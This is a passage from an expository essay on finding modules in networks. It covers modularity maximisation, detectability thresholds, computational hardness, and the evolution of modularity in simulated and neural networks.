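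A short description still doesn't guarantee natural boundaries. Dividing the circle of 200 people into ten arcs shortens the description, because people in the same arc are much more likely to know each other. The arcs contain real information about who sits near whom, but their boundaries are arbitrary. Peixoto makes a similar point about networks laid out in space, and compares the groups to the bars of a histogram, which approximate a smooth curve.

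*Community detection in networks* proves that maximising Q, with the right resolution parameter, finds the most likely division under a restricted block model in which all groups are statistically alike. Peixoto replies that this requires the researcher to know the number of groups and the strength of the links in advance, and every group to have the same total degree. Even then, finding the most likely division would not penalise extra groups.

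### Describing a network and explaining it

Peixoto calls a method descriptive if it finds patterns in the network as it stands, and inferential if it is meant to recover the process that produced them. The modularity score is descriptive, and so is Infomap, because it models a walker on the network rather than how the edges arose.

He illustrates the difference with a network of 13 nodes with 20 edges each and 230 nodes with one each, all joined at random. Most methods find 13 clear communities, one around each large node. Removing 13 edges would separate these communities, which would be useful to know if a disease were spreading along the edges. But the random process never made members of the same community more likely to connect with each other, and a second network made the same way would have unrelated communities.

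Peixoto proposes choosing between the two kinds of method by asking whether the conclusions would be any less useful if the network turned out to be random. A chip designer who wants to place connected transistors close together can answer no, because the chip works equally well however the wiring pattern arose. A sociologist who concludes that people prefer friends of their own kind has to answer yes, and therefore needs an inferential method.

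Some researchers defend a wider use of descriptive methods. Rosvall, Delvenne and colleagues (2017), in *Different approaches to community detection*, had already argued that researchers look for communities for different reasons, so ranking all the methods on one kind of test network is misleading. In *Practices versus modeling*, a set of conference slides, Jacomy replies to Peixoto that inference is not superior when nobody can assume a suitable model, when the researcher does not use the model to explain anything, or when the result is unusable for the researcher's purpose. Some analysts use groups to label their material before interpreting it, and need a manageable number of them. Jacomy observes that maximising Q gives more homogeneous clusters than Peixoto's algorithm, which is a bias in an explanatory model but an advantage for this work.

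Peixoto also accepts descriptive methods for practical tasks, so the two disagree mainly about interpretation. By his test, an analyst who uses the groups to decide which 500 web pages to read first loses little if the links are random. But if the same analyst then writes that the debate has five camps, most readers will take this as a claim about the people involved, and that claim would be false if the camps came from chance.

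*Evaluating Overfit and Underfit in Models of Network Community Structure* (2018) compared 16 methods on 572 real networks and found that Infomap and maximising Q both tend to overfit, meaning they treat noise as structure. Peixoto notes that inferential methods usually predicted missing edges better in this comparison, although some descriptive methods beat them on a minority of the networks.

### Evidence from outside the network

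Researchers often check communities against other facts about the nodes, as Blondel and colleagues did with the languages of Belgian phone users. Peel and colleagues warn that disagreement between the communities and these facts is much harder to interpret than agreement. The algorithm may have failed, the facts may be unrelated to the edges, the communities may reflect some other aspect of the network, or the network may have no communities.

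Even the factions in the karate club are an imperfect standard for checking detected modules. One member supported the club's president in the dispute but joined the instructor's faction, because he was two weeks away from his black belt exam and would otherwise have had to start again as a novice.

Peel and colleagues propose a test that doesn't search for the best division. The researcher divides the nodes by a known attribute and measures how well a block model with those groups describes the network. They then shuffle the attribute among the nodes many times and count how often the shuffled groups do as well. Since the researcher fixes the division in advance, a good fit can't come from picking the best of 10¹⁵⁰ possible divisions. In three networks among the same lawyers, for friendship, joint work and advice, dividing by office and dividing by status each did far better than chance,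 which shows that a network can have more than one real division.

### No free lunch

Peel and colleagues also prove two theorems about the limits of community detection. The first is that a network's edges do not determine a single correct division, because different processes with different groups can produce exactly the same edges. The second, a "no free lunch" theorem, is that every method has the same accuracy when accuracy is corrected for lucky guesses and averaged over all possible community detection problems.

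*Evaluating Overfit and Underfit* takes this to mean that a method which does better on some networks must do worse on others. Peixoto objects that the theorem counts every pairing of a network with a division as a problem, however unrelated they are. In almost all such pairings, the edges contain no information about the groups, so no method can do better than guessing. Averaged over all pairings, a method that ignores the network and always returns the same division does as well as any other. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out that one method is better on average across all networks whose edges depend on the groups.

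Peel and colleagues say that one method may be best for a restricted class, such as gene networks, but they consider the search for a universally best method futile. Peixoto is more optimistic. He argues that a researcher can combine about a thousand models into one using at most ten extra bits. This helps only if one of the models suits the network.

### Real groups that nobody can recover

A researcher could use exactly the right model and still fail. Suppose a network of n nodes has q equal groups. Two nodes share an edge with probability c_in/n if they belong to the same group and c_out/n if they do not. Decelle and colleagues used methods from statistical physics to argue that, in a large sparse network, efficient algorithms can label the nodes better than chance when

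|c_in − c_out| > q√c

where c is the mean degree. For two groups and a mean degree of 5, the threshold is 2√5, or about 4.47. If c_in is 8 and c_out is 2, the difference is 6 and the groups are recoverable. A node then has four neighbours in its own group, on average, and one in the other. If c_in is 7 and c_out is 3, the difference is only 4. A node still has 3.5 neighbours in its own group and 1.5 in the other, so the groups are real and strongly affect who connects with whom, but they are not recoverable.

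The reason is how information about a node's group passes along the edges. In the network with 7 and 3, a neighbour belongs to a node's own group with probability 0.7, which gives a correlation of 0.4. At two steps the correlation is 0.4², or 0.16, and it shrinks by the same factor with each further step, while the number of nodes grows about fivefold. The evidence each node provides depends on the square of its correlation, so the total evidence changes by a factor of 5 × 0.4² = 0.8 per step and shrinks with distance. In the network with 8 and 2, the correlation is 0.6 and the factor is 5 × 0.6² = 1.8, so the total evidence grows.

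Decelle and colleagues use an algorithm called belief propagation, which starts from random guesses and repeatedly updates each node's probability of belonging to each group, based on the probabilities of its neighbours. Above the threshold, a slight bias towards the correct groups grows until the probabilities settle, in a time roughly proportional to the size of the network. Below the threshold, the bias disappears and every node ends up equally likely to be in each group.

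Mathematicians have since proved much of this. According to *Stochastic block models with many communities and the Kesten–Stigum bound* (Chin, Mossel and colleagues, 2025), a line of research ending with Abbe and Sandon in 2018 proved that efficient algorithms work above the threshold for any fixed number of groups. Mossel, Neeman and Sly proved that, for two equal groups, no algorithm can beat chance below the threshold in the limit of large networks, however long it runs.

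These examples also show that the modularity score can be a poor guide. The true division scores 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 in the unrecoverable network and 0.3 in the recoverable one. A large random network with the same mean degree has a division that scores about 0.54, according to Guimerà and colleagues' formula. Real groups, even ones an algorithm can recover, may therefore score lower than the best chance pattern.

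Adding edges can make the groups recoverable, but adding nodes does not help if the mean degree stays the same. With 70 per cent of edges inside the groups, two groups become recoverable once the mean degree exceeds 6.25. *Comparative Study for Inference of Hidden Classes in Stochastic Block Models* (2012) notes that the unrecoverable range disappears in dense networks, where the mean degree grows with the number of nodes. According to *Statistical Mechanics of Semi-Supervised Clustering in Sparse Graphs* (2011), knowing the correct groups of any fixed fraction of nodes in advance, however small, also removes the threshold. But evidence from those nodes fades with distance, so a very small fraction may only slightly improve how well the other nodes are grouped.

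### Groups that are recoverable only in principle

With more groups, failing the threshold test does not always mean that the information is missing. *Slow Beats Fast at the Kesten-Stigum Threshold* (2026) recounts proofs that the threshold is the true limit for three or four groups when the mean degree is large, but not for five or more. When a network with five or more groups falls just below the threshold, its edges can still contain enough information to beat chance, but nobody knows a fast way to use it. Checking every labelling is possible in principle, but 1,000 nodes in five groups have about 10⁶⁹⁹ labellings.

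For five groups with no edges inside any of them, the threshold formula requires a mean degree above 16. Decelle and colleagues found that the groups are detectable in principle at a somewhat lower mean degree, but that belief propagation finds them at that degree only if it starts close to the right answer. For groups with more edges inside than between them, they considered the range where detection is possible but hard too narrow to matter in realistic networks.

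Nobody has proved that fast algorithms are impossible in this range. The main evidence that they are comes from the low-degree method, which *Low degree conjecture implies sharp computational thresholds in stochastic block model* (2025) describes as a heuristic for judging how hard typical cases are. Researchers prove that no formula of limited complexity calculated from the edges, such as a count of triangles or other small patterns, is good enough, but a different sort of algorithm might still succeed.

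Chin and colleagues give evidence of this kind that recovery below the threshold is hard when the number of groups is much smaller than √n, which is 1,000 in a network of a million nodes. For more groups, they identify a different threshold and leave open whether it is the limit for fast algorithms. *Algorithmic Contiguity from Low-Degree Heuristic II* (2026) cites stronger evidence for smaller numbers of groups, which suggests that the running time below the threshold must grow exponentially with some power of n.

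Chin and colleagues also show that, when the number of groups grows with the network, detecting that groups exist is easy even where recovering them is hard. A researcher may therefore have good evidence that a network has modules without being able to say which nodes belong to each one.

### Three ways to find nothing

A search for modules can fail for three different reasons, and each calls for a different response:

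| Situation | Example | Would more computing help? | Would more edges per node help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| There are no modules | Edges placed at random | No | No |
| The data cannot reveal the modules | Two groups, c_in = 7 and c_out = 3 | No | Yes |
| The modules are too costly to find | Five groups with no internal edges, mean degree just below 16 | Only in small networks | Yes |

Rivelli's two causes of antimodularity correspond to having no modules and having modules that take too much computation to find. Neither cause fits well when a system has groups that shaped its connections but the basic description contains too little information for any algorithm to identify them. A biologist in this case should measure more interactions before concluding that the cell has no modules.

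These situations are hard to distinguish using a single network. Belief propagation may return the same uninformative answer in all three, while maximising Q may return attractive but meaningless groups. The thresholds are little help with a real network, because they describe very large networks generated by a block model, and nobody knows a real network's c_in and c_out before finding its groups. If the search fails on a sparse network, recording more interactions or looking up the roles of a few nodes will usually help more than running the same program for longer.

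## How hard is it to compute the best partition?

For a small network, a program can find the best division by scoring every one. At a billion divisions per second, it would take about 14 hours to score the 52 trillion divisions of twenty elements. The 34 members of the karate club can be divided in about 2 × 10²⁸ ways, which would take about 670 billion years to score at the same rate. Any practical method therefore has to skip nearly all the divisions, possibly including the best one.

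### Where the hardness comes from

Brandes, Delling and colleagues (2006), in *Maximizing Modularity is hard*, proved that deciding whether a network has a division with a modularity score Q of at least K is NP-complete. So no polynomial-time algorithm can find the highest Q for every network unless P equals NP.

Their proof shows that a fast algorithm for this problem would also solve a number puzzle called 3-Partition. The puzzle starts with 3k whole numbers that add up to kb, each more than a quarter of b and less than half of it. The task is to decide whether they can be split into k sets that each add up to b. For example, the numbers 2, 2, 2, 2, 3 and 3 can be split into two sets that each add up to 7.

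To turn this example into a network, we draw two cliques of 14 nodes each, because the six numbers add up to 14. We then add one extra node for each number and connect it to that many nodes in each clique. For example, a node for a 3 connects to three nodes in each clique. We arrange these edges so that every clique node has exactly one edge to an extra node. The network has 34 nodes and 210 edges.

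Brandes and colleagues show that the best division of such a network has one group for each clique. Splitting a clique would lose too many internal edges, and merging two cliques would raise the expected share of edges too much. Every extra node belongs in one of these groups, since leaving it out would lower Q.

The only remaining choice is which clique each extra node joins. The node for a 3 adds three internal edges to whichever group it joins, so 196 of the 210 edges lie inside groups whatever we choose. But Q subtracts a term that depends on the squares of the groups' total degrees, which is smallest when the two totals are equal. They are equal exactly when the numbers in each group sum to 7, and Q is then 13/30, or about 0.43333. If we put 2, 2 and 2 with one clique and 2, 3 and 3 with the other, Q is about 0.43329. So a division with Q = 13/30 exists exactly when the puzzle has a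 solution.

3-Partition is easy to solve with six small numbers, but nobody knows a fast method that works for thousands of numbers. The size of the cliques depends on the values of the numbers, so numbers in the trillions would produce a network too large to build. The proof still works because 3-Partition is NP-complete even when the numbers are fairly small.

### Asking for less

Narrower versions of the problem can also be NP-hard. A bipartite network has two kinds of node, such as buyers and sellers, and every edge joins one kind to the other. Miyauchi and Sukegawa (2018) prove in *Maximizing Barber's bipartite modularity is also hard* that maximising a version of Q designed for these networks is NP-hard.

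Limiting the number of groups does not make the problem easy either. Meeks and Skerman (2019), in *The parameterised complexity of computing the maximum modularity of a graph*, report that finding the best division into two groups is NP-hard, even if every node has the same number of edges, for any fixed number of nine or more. But the best division into at most c groups always scores more than 1 − 1/c of the maximum possible without a limit, so ten groups are enough for 90 per cent of it.

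Unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can find, for every network, a division that scores at least a fixed fraction of the maximum, whether that fraction is half or a hundredth. Meeks and Skerman mention an exception for certain families of scale-free networks, in which a few nodes have very many edges.

Some algorithms guarantee a score within a fixed distance of the maximum. For several years the smallest guaranteed distance was about 0.421, until García-Soriano and Miyauchi (2026) reduced it to 0.379 in *Hermite Brings a Laptop*. These algorithms first give each node an arrow in a high-dimensional space, so that the arrows of nodes that belong together tend to point in similar directions. They then draw several arrows at random and put each node in the group of the random arrow closest to its own.

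The guarantee is weak for most purposes. If the best division scores 0.6, the algorithm is only guaranteed to find one that scores at least 0.22. If the best division scores 0.36, as it does for the two triangles joined by an edge, the guarantee is useless, because putting all the nodes in one group already scores 0.

### Networks with a simple structure

The problem is easier for some restricted kinds of network, such as those with a small vertex cover, which is a set of nodes that includes at least one end of every edge. For example, if an airline has five hubs and a thousand other airports, and every route starts or ends at a hub, the hubs are a vertex cover. Meeks and Skerman prove that maximising Q is fixed-parameter tractable in the size of the smallest vertex cover.

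In the best division, every group is connected and no group is a single node, so every group must include a hub. There are only 52 ways to divide five hubs. The other airports come in at most 32 types, since only an airport's routes to the hubs matter. For each division of the hubs, the algorithm only has to work out how many airports of each type to put in each group.

Unfortunately, networks with dense modules have large vertex covers. A vertex cover must include at least four nodes of every five-node clique, so for the ring of 30 cliques it must include at least 120 of the 150 nodes.

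Treewidth, a measure of how far a network is from being a tree, is more useful here. The ring of five-node cliques has a treewidth of at most 5, no matter how long the ring is. For any fixed treewidth, Meeks and Skerman give an algorithm that finds the highest Q in polynomial time. But the exponent of n in its running time grows with the treewidth, and they show that an algorithm without this drawback is unlikely to exist. A clique of 100 nodes has a treewidth of 99, so their method suits long, thin networks better than networks with large dense groups.

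### A stricter kind of module

Graph theorists use the term "modular decomposition" for something unrelated to the modularity score. They call a set of nodes a module if each outside node has edges either to all the members or to none. If four shops all buy from the same two suppliers and nobody else, the four shops are a module, even though they never trade with each other. This is a strict form of the narrow-interface criterion, because a single node can replace the module without losing any information about its outside connections.

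A densely connected group is not necessarily a module in this sense. In the network with the two triangles A, B, C and D, E, F, the triangle A, B, C is not a module because D has an edge to C but not to A or B. The only modules apart from single nodes and the whole network are the pair A, B and the pair E, F.

To find a module, an algorithm can start with a set of two nodes and look for a splitter, a node outside the set with edges to some of its members but not others. Any module that contains the two starting nodes must also contain the splitter, so the algorithm adds it to the set and looks for another. It stops when no splitters are left. On a path of four nodes, the algorithm ends with the whole path whichever pair it starts from, so the path has only trivial modules.

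A network can have a huge number of modules. In a clique, for example, every set of nodes is a module. But each network has a unique tree that records all its modules, as a Boolean function does. According to Habib and Paul (2009), in *A Survey on Algorithmic Aspects of Modular Decomposition*, the first polynomial-time algorithm for computing a network's tree was published in 1972 and took a number of steps proportional to n⁴, where n is the number of nodes. In 1994, two independent papers gave algorithms that take time proportional to the size of the network.

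The drawback is that most networks have only trivial modules of this kind. Suppose a network has 50 nodes, and each pair shares an edge with probability one half. Two given nodes form a module only if each of the other 48 has edges to both or to neither, which has a probability of 1 in 2⁴⁸. There are 1,225 pairs, so fewer than one such network in 200 billion has a two-node module.

Habib, Mouatadid and colleagues note in *(α, β)-Modules in Graphs* (2021) that some networks from real data seem to have many modules. Some of these may not be very interesting. For example, in a sparse network of friends, two people whose only friend is the same third person form a module.

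### Allowing exceptions

Real data contain errors and exceptions, so Habib and colleagues relax the definition. In an (α, β)-module, each outside node must have edges either to all but at most α members or to at most β members. The triangle A, B, C qualifies when α is 0 and β is 1, because D has an edge to only one of its members.

This small change removes much of what made the strict version easy. Combining two overlapping strict modules always gives another module, which is one of the properties that lead to a unique tree. When exceptions are allowed, the combined group may not be a module. For example, if β is 1, an outsider who knows one person in each of two overlapping groups may know two people in the combined group, which is one too many. Habib and colleagues prove that every network large enough to divide still has a decomposition tree, but some networks have exponentially many.

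Finding the tree with the fewest parts at its first level is NP-complete, even when α is 0 and β is 1. The proof uses an older result by Chvátal that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network can be cut in two so that no node has more than one edge across the cut. This holds even if no node has more than four edges. The two triangles can be cut this way at the edge between C and D. Habib and colleagues suspect that finding any tree at all is also hard, but they have not proved it.

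Part of the problem is tractable. An algorithm can compute the smallest non-trivial (α, β)-modules in a number of steps proportional to m × n^(α+β+1), where n is the number of nodes and m is the number of edges. With 1,000 nodes and 5,000 edges, that is about five billion steps when α + β is 1, and each additional exception allowed multiplies that number by a thousand.

Bui-Xuan, Habib and colleagues extend strict modules to structures other than networks in *Algorithmic Aspects of a General Modular Decomposition Theory* and find a similar limit. Many of the algorithms still work, but the researchers know of no decomposition theorem that covers every case. The usual decomposition tree still exists if a single element can always represent a module.

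### How often do heuristics find the best division?

Louvain and Leiden give up the guarantee of finding the best division in exchange for speed. To measure how far their results fall short, researchers need the true maximum modularity, which they can compute for small networks by integer programming. Each pair of nodes gets a variable that is 0 if the two are in the same group and 1 if they are not. Rules require that if A is in the same group as B, and B is in the same group as C, then A is in the same group as C. The simplest version needs about 500 million of these rules for a network of 1,000 nodes, though later versions need far fewer.

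The solver first allows the variables to be fractions, which makes the problem much easier and gives an upper bound on the score of any valid division. It then narrows the gap between this bound and the score of the best division found so far. When the gap closes, the solver has proved that no division scores higher.

*Heuristic Modularity Maximization Algorithms for Community Detection Rarely Return an Optimal Partition* (Aref, Mostajabdaveh and Chheda, 2023) compared eight heuristics with an exact solver on 60 real networks and 20 random ones, none with more than 2,812 edges. Combo, a heuristic that merges, splits and recombines groups, found an optimal partition for 55 per cent of the networks, Leiden for 36 per cent and Louvain for 19 per cent.

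The average for all eight heuristics was also 19 per cent, but this is somewhat unfairly low because it includes a method that never found the maximum. That method looks for agreement among many high-scoring divisions rather than for the single best one.

Aref and Mostajabdaveh (2023), in *Analyzing Modularity Maximization in Approximation, Heuristic, and Graph Neural Network Algorithms*, repeated the comparison on 104 networks, of which 54 were real and 50 were artificial with modules built in. The average heuristic now succeeded on 44 per cent of them, and Combo on 90 per cent. The most likely reason for the improvement is that networks with clear modules are easier. Aref and Mostajabdaveh also observe that networks resembling random ones can take far longer to solve, whichever algorithm is used.

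They also tested Bayan, an algorithm developed by Aref's own group, which lets the user set how far below the maximum the result may be. At its strictest setting, Bayan found a best division for 91 per cent of the networks, just one network more than Combo, and took a median of about two seconds on a laptop. Its main advantage over Combo is that it gives a limit on how far the answer might be from the maximum.

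### Does missing the maximum matter?

Both studies found divisions that scored more than 95 per cent of the maximum but had little resemblance to any best division. In the larger study, some had a similarity below 0.5, on a measure where 1 means identical and values near 0 mean no more alike than chance.

One of the networks shows friendships among a Facebook user's friends. Its best division has 28 groups and a Q of 0.7157714. Combo found one with 13 groups and a Q of 0.7157709. The similarity between the two divisions was 0.949, so most of the extra groups are probably very small.

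Aref and colleagues found that 89 per cent of the networks in the first study had only one best division. The others had several, which usually differed in the placement of a few nodes. A map of which US states share a border was an exception. Its two best divisions had a similarity of only 0.34, because one merged five groups of the other. Aref and colleagues conclude that the many competing divisions other researchers complain about may result from failing to maximise Q.

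This conclusion gives too much weight to the maximum. The competing divisions exist whether or not an algorithm stops at one of them, and the highest Q may be only slightly above the next. In the Facebook network the margin was 0.0000005. In any network of that study, a single edge contributes at least 0.00035 to the share of edges inside groups, about 700 times that margin, so one wrongly recorded friendship could change which division has the highest Q. Aref and colleagues do not claim that this division is the best description of a network.

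### Larger networks

Exact methods are improving. *Troika algorithm* (Aref and Ng, 2025) presents a solver that handles networks of up to 5,000 edges on ordinary hardware and guarantees a result within a user-chosen distance of the maximum. It repeatedly picks three nodes whose grouping in the fractional solution is inconsistent, then considers the case where all three are together and the case where at least two of the three pairs are apart. It was faster than Gurobi, a leading commercial solver, on most of the benchmark problems. *Exact computation of the network modularity with branch-and-bound* (2026) introduces another exact method, which uses an upper bound designed for Q instead of the general-purpose bounds in commercial solvers.

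These networks are still tiny compared with the network of 118 million web pages that Blondel and colleagues divided with Louvain. For a network that large, nobody knows how far the result is from the maximum. Aref and colleagues argue that heuristics are unlikely to do better on large networks than on small ones, which is reasonable but untested.

### Are real systems antimodular because of this?

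Rivelli relies on the NP-hardness of maximising Q to argue that some antimodularity is objective. The proof supports this less than one might expect. In the network built from 2, 2, 2, 2, 3 and 3, the two cliques are easy to see and contain 28 of the 34 nodes. The hard part is placing the other six nodes, because each has equally many edges to both cliques. Even putting all six with the same clique leaves Q only about 0.002 below its maximum. An observer who stopped looking for the exact maximum would still have an excellent modular description of this network.

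The result about fixed fractions means that even a rough answer can be hard to guarantee, but García-Soriano and Miyauchi's algorithm limits which networks this applies to. If the best division scores at least 0.5, their algorithm guarantees at least 0.121, or 24 per cent of the maximum. The same reasoning gives some fixed fraction for any cut-off above 0.379. So the networks for which no fixed fraction can be guaranteed must have best scores of about 0.38 or less, which excludes most of the range that Newman and Girvan reported for strong community structure.

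Rivelli's case is stronger for an observer who needs to know exactly which group each element belongs to. Comparisons with exact solvers show that popular heuristics often group elements differently from the best division, even when the scores are close. This supports his warning that a high score does not guarantee a good description. However, the evidence concerns particular heuristics, and the same studies computed the exact answer for every network they used.

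The yeast gene network that Rivelli discusses has 1,079 links, well within the size that exact solvers have handled. A laptop could probably find its division with the highest Q, although searching the network for ten-node motifs may take centuries. Current solvers cannot find an exact answer for networks with millions of edges, though the theorem does not show that any particular one of these networks is hard to solve.

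## Why do some systems become modular and others not?

Simon used a parable to explain why evolution might favour systems built from parts inside parts. Two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, make equally complex watches of 1,000 parts each. Customers often telephone, and when a watchmaker puts down an unfinished assembly to answer, it falls apart. Tempus builds each watch in one go. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger subassembly, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch, so he loses only the assembly he is working on when he is interrupted.

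Suppose that the phone rings with probability p = 0.01 while a watchmaker is adding any one part. The expected number of steps needed to finish an assembly of n parts is

((1 − p)⁻ⁿ − 1) / p

For Tempus, n is 1,000, and a watch takes about 2.3 million steps. For Hora, n is 10, and an assembly takes about 10.6 steps. Each of Hora's watches needs 111 assemblies (100 small ones, ten larger ones and the watch itself), or about 1,170 steps. Tempus therefore takes nearly 2,000 times as long.

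Simon's own quick estimate is that Hora builds watches about 4,000 times as fast as Tempus. This makes Hora look about twice as fast as he is, because Simon counted only five parts' work for each of Hora's attempts, which is the average loss when a phone call interrupts him. Nine in ten of Hora's attempts succeed, and those take ten parts' work.

Hora's advantage also depends heavily on how often the phone rings. If p is 0.001, Tempus needs about 1,720 steps and Hora about 1,120, so Hora is only about one and a half times as fast.

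In the parable, Simon assumes that stable subassemblies exist. He concludes that the time a complex biological form takes to evolve depends critically on how many stable intermediate forms are available. He admits that his model of parts drifting together and apart is not very realistic, though he thinks it understates the advantage of hierarchy. A stable subassembly is also not necessarily a module. Hora's subassemblies hold together on the bench, but once they are in the watch, a gear in one may depend on gears in another at every tick. The parable explains why complex things might form from stable pieces, but not why each piece would have its own function.

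### Goals that change

Researchers can study why some systems become modular and others don't by simulating evolution on a computer. They start with a population of random networks, copy the best ones with small random changes, and repeat this for thousands of generations.

In 2005, Kashtan and Alon ran simulations in which the goal kept changing but the subproblems stayed the same. One task used an artificial retina with four pixels on the left and four on the right. The goal switched between reporting whether there was an object on both sides and reporting whether there was one on either side. Both goals require checking each side for an object, so only the last step differs.

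Networks that evolved under changing goals became modular and adapted quickly after each change, while networks that evolved under a fixed goal did neither. Kashtan and Alon argue that repeated changes favour networks that are only a few mutations away from a good solution to each goal. For example, a network with separate left and right detectors can switch from "both" to "either" by changing how it combines their outputs, while a non-modular network might need changes in many places. In *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009) found the same effect in a model simple enough to solve with equations.

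Bacteria in changeable environments tend to have more modular metabolic networks, which gives the idea some support from nature. But nobody knows how many natural environments change in this particular way, or whether they change often enough. In simulations, changing goals do not always produce modules. In *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks*, the targets alternated as hosts and parasites evolved against each other, and modularity did not increase under any combination of settings.

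*Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* proposes an explanation that does not require changing goals. An animal's cells share the same genes but need different patterns of gene activity in different parts of the body. Modules help a new pattern evolve without disturbing the old ones. This seems to explain the body parts of plants and animals better than changing goals do, because those parts face fairly steady demands.

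### A cost on connections

*The evolutionary origins of modularity* (Clune, Mouret and Lipson, 2013) found that modules can evolve under a fixed goal if connections reduce fitness. Real connections take material to build and energy to run, and there is good evidence that evolution has shortened the wiring of brains.

The networks were tested on all 256 possible patterns of an eight-pixel retina and had to detect whether there was an object on both sides. In 50 runs, only the share of correct answers determined which networks reproduced. In another 50, selection also favored networks with a low summed squared length of connections, although this length affected selection only a quarter of the time. Each run lasted 25,000 generations.

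The typical modularity score Q was 0.42 with the cost and 0.18 without it. The best division into two groups separated the left inputs from the right inputs in 56 per cent of runs with the cost and in none without it. The median network was perfect with the cost and 98 per cent correct without it, perhaps because networks with fewer connections have less to optimise.

Clune and colleagues then took perfect networks and changed the goal from "both" to "either". Networks that had evolved with the cost typically adapted in 3 generations, and the others in 65. When the goal changed from "either" to "both", they took 12 and about 220 generations, respectively.

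A search for the best possible network at each combination of connection cost and modularity showed why performance alone did not produce modules. Perfect networks existed at every level of modularity, so selection for correct answers did not favour the modular ones. But the perfect networks with the lowest connection costs were all highly modular. Changing the goals at the most effective rate produced about as much modularity as the connection cost did, and combining the two produced more than either alone.

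In one of their control experiments, networks performed a task that requires information from the whole retina at once, so it has no left and right parts. The connection cost still raised Q, though less than on the original task. A network may therefore have a modular wiring diagram only because connections were penalized, even if its task has no separate parts.

Selection against connections may also explain Simon's modules inside modules. Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2015), in *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy*, found that networks evolved a hierarchy when selection penalized connections. Without that penalty they did not, even when the task was hierarchical.

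### Thompson's circuit

Evolution can also produce a system that works well and has no obvious parts. Thompson (1997), in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, evolved a circuit on a chip whose cells can be rewired by software. The circuit had to output one voltage for a 1 kHz tone and another for a 10 kHz tone. It could use 100 cells but had no clock, even though each cell reacts in a few billionths of a second, about 100,000 times faster than the tones vary. Over two to three weeks, Thompson evolved a population of 50 circuits, testing every candidate on the real chip. After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit made no visible errors.

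He then looked for the largest set of cells that he could fix at constant values without affecting the circuit. Only 32 cells had to stay active. Some had no wired path to the circuit's output. The output of one cell was not connected to anything, yet fixing its value severely disrupted the circuit. Thompson suspected that such cells influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic effects.

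This is a problem for anyone searching for modules, because the obvious way to describe the circuit, as a list of cells and the wires between them, leaves out interactions that it depends on, and a better algorithm would not help. The circuit also depended on physical details such as temperature. It worked perfectly over the range of about 10°C in which it had evolved, but made errors when Thompson warmed the chip with a light bulb or opened the laboratory windows on a cool evening. When he moved the circuit to another corner of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 per cent.

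Thompson found the lack of modularity in the wiring unsurprising, since nothing in his method favoured modules. However, he inferred this lack from the circuit diagram, which has many feedback loops, and did not test possible divisions. The circuit is a good example of a system that is hard to divide in the usual way, but he did not prove that it has no modules.

He contrasts it with ordinary engineering, in which a human designer breaks a circuit into parts that someone can understand one at a time, then restricts how the parts interact. Designed systems may therefore be modular partly because their designers could not have managed otherwise, a constraint that does not apply to evolution.

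### Training with noise

An artificial neural network consists of simple units, usually arranged in layers. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and turns it into an output, called its activity. Training gradually adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, which measures the network's errors on a set of examples. Researchers who want modules can add a penalty to the loss, much as Clune and colleagues added one to selection.

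In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025) gave a network four inputs and four outputs. Each output had to be a different curved function of just one input, so the ideal network has four separate channels. Ordinary training did not find them. There are many more solutions that mix the inputs in early layers and separate them again in later ones.

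Adding noise to the units produced modules, but only if the noise increased with a unit's activity instead of staying constant. In a mixed network, the first output may include contributions from the other three inputs that cancel out exactly. Noise disrupts this cancellation, so the network makes smaller errors if it keeps the channels separate.

Qian and colleagues worked out a penalty that has a similar effect without any randomness:

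penalty = sum over all connections of w² × h²

Here w is the weight of the connection and h is the activity of the unit that sends the signal. A connection has a large penalty if it is both strong and from a very active unit.

They compared this penalty with several more familiar methods:

| Method | Did modules appear? |
|---|---|
| Penalty on squared weights (weight decay) | No |
| Penalty on absolute weights | No clear modules, but few connections remained |
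| Penalty on activity alone | Yes, but some units stopped working permanently |
| Penalty on weights times activity | Yes |
| Randomly switching off 5 per cent of units (dropout) | Yes |

They measured modularity by grouping units that receive similar inputs and checking for a sharp break after the fourth group, so their results cannot be compared with values of Q.

Where the network forms separate channels depends on the task, not only on the penalty. When one version of the task required combining two of the inputs before applying the functions, the network combined them in the first layer and kept four channels in the later ones. When another version required combining two results at the end, the network did so only in the last layer. This is better evidence than a high score that the modules follow the structure of the task.

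When Qian and colleagues used noise to produce modularity, stronger noise made the network more modular but less accurate. With the penalty, the main drawback was that the number of examples needed for modules to appear grew exponentially with the number of independent inputs. They estimate that if one input needs ten examples, four inputs need roughly 40,000 and eight need roughly 800 million. Given enough examples, networks trained with the penalty were more robust to noise than networks trained with weight decay.

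Another option is to build the modules in from the start. Qian and colleagues did this for a function of two inputs and trained the network on two opposite quarters of a disc. The modular network usually gave accurate answers in the other two quarters, whereas a fully connected network did not. But this approach requires knowing in advance how the task divides.

### Keeping two halves independent

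Tomoda, Tsuda and Yamaguti (2025), in *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Optimization*, studied recurrent networks, in which units feed signals back to one another over time. They split the units into two halves and penalised the mutual information between them, which is how much one half's activity reveals about the other's. A second neural network estimated this quantity during training.

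One task was to remember two independent on/off settings, each controlled by its own pulses. All 20 networks trained with the penalty succeeded, as did all 20 trained without it. Tomoda and colleagues calculated Q for the two halves. The maximum for two equal groups is 0.5. When they used correlations between the activities of units, Q averaged 0.30 with the penalty and −0.02 without it. When they used connection weights, it averaged only 0.11 with the penalty.

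In half of the runs with the penalty, the weights showed no clear modules. In one of these runs, one half of the network did nearly all the computation while the other produced mostly noise. The two halves shared very little information, so the penalty was low even though the network had not divided the task between them.

The other task was to separate a mixture of two chaotic signals. The networks recovered about 97 per cent of the variation in the original signals. Q was 0.38 for correlations and 0.09 for weights; without the penalty, Q for weights was about zero. When Tomoda and colleagues removed weight decay, Q for weights fell to 0.01, but Q for correlations did not change.

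They call the pattern of correlations functional modularity, but correlations do not show what each half does. Two groups of units can be active at different times and still both be necessary for the same output. Disabling one half at a time would have tested each half's function more directly.

### Pressures in ordinary training

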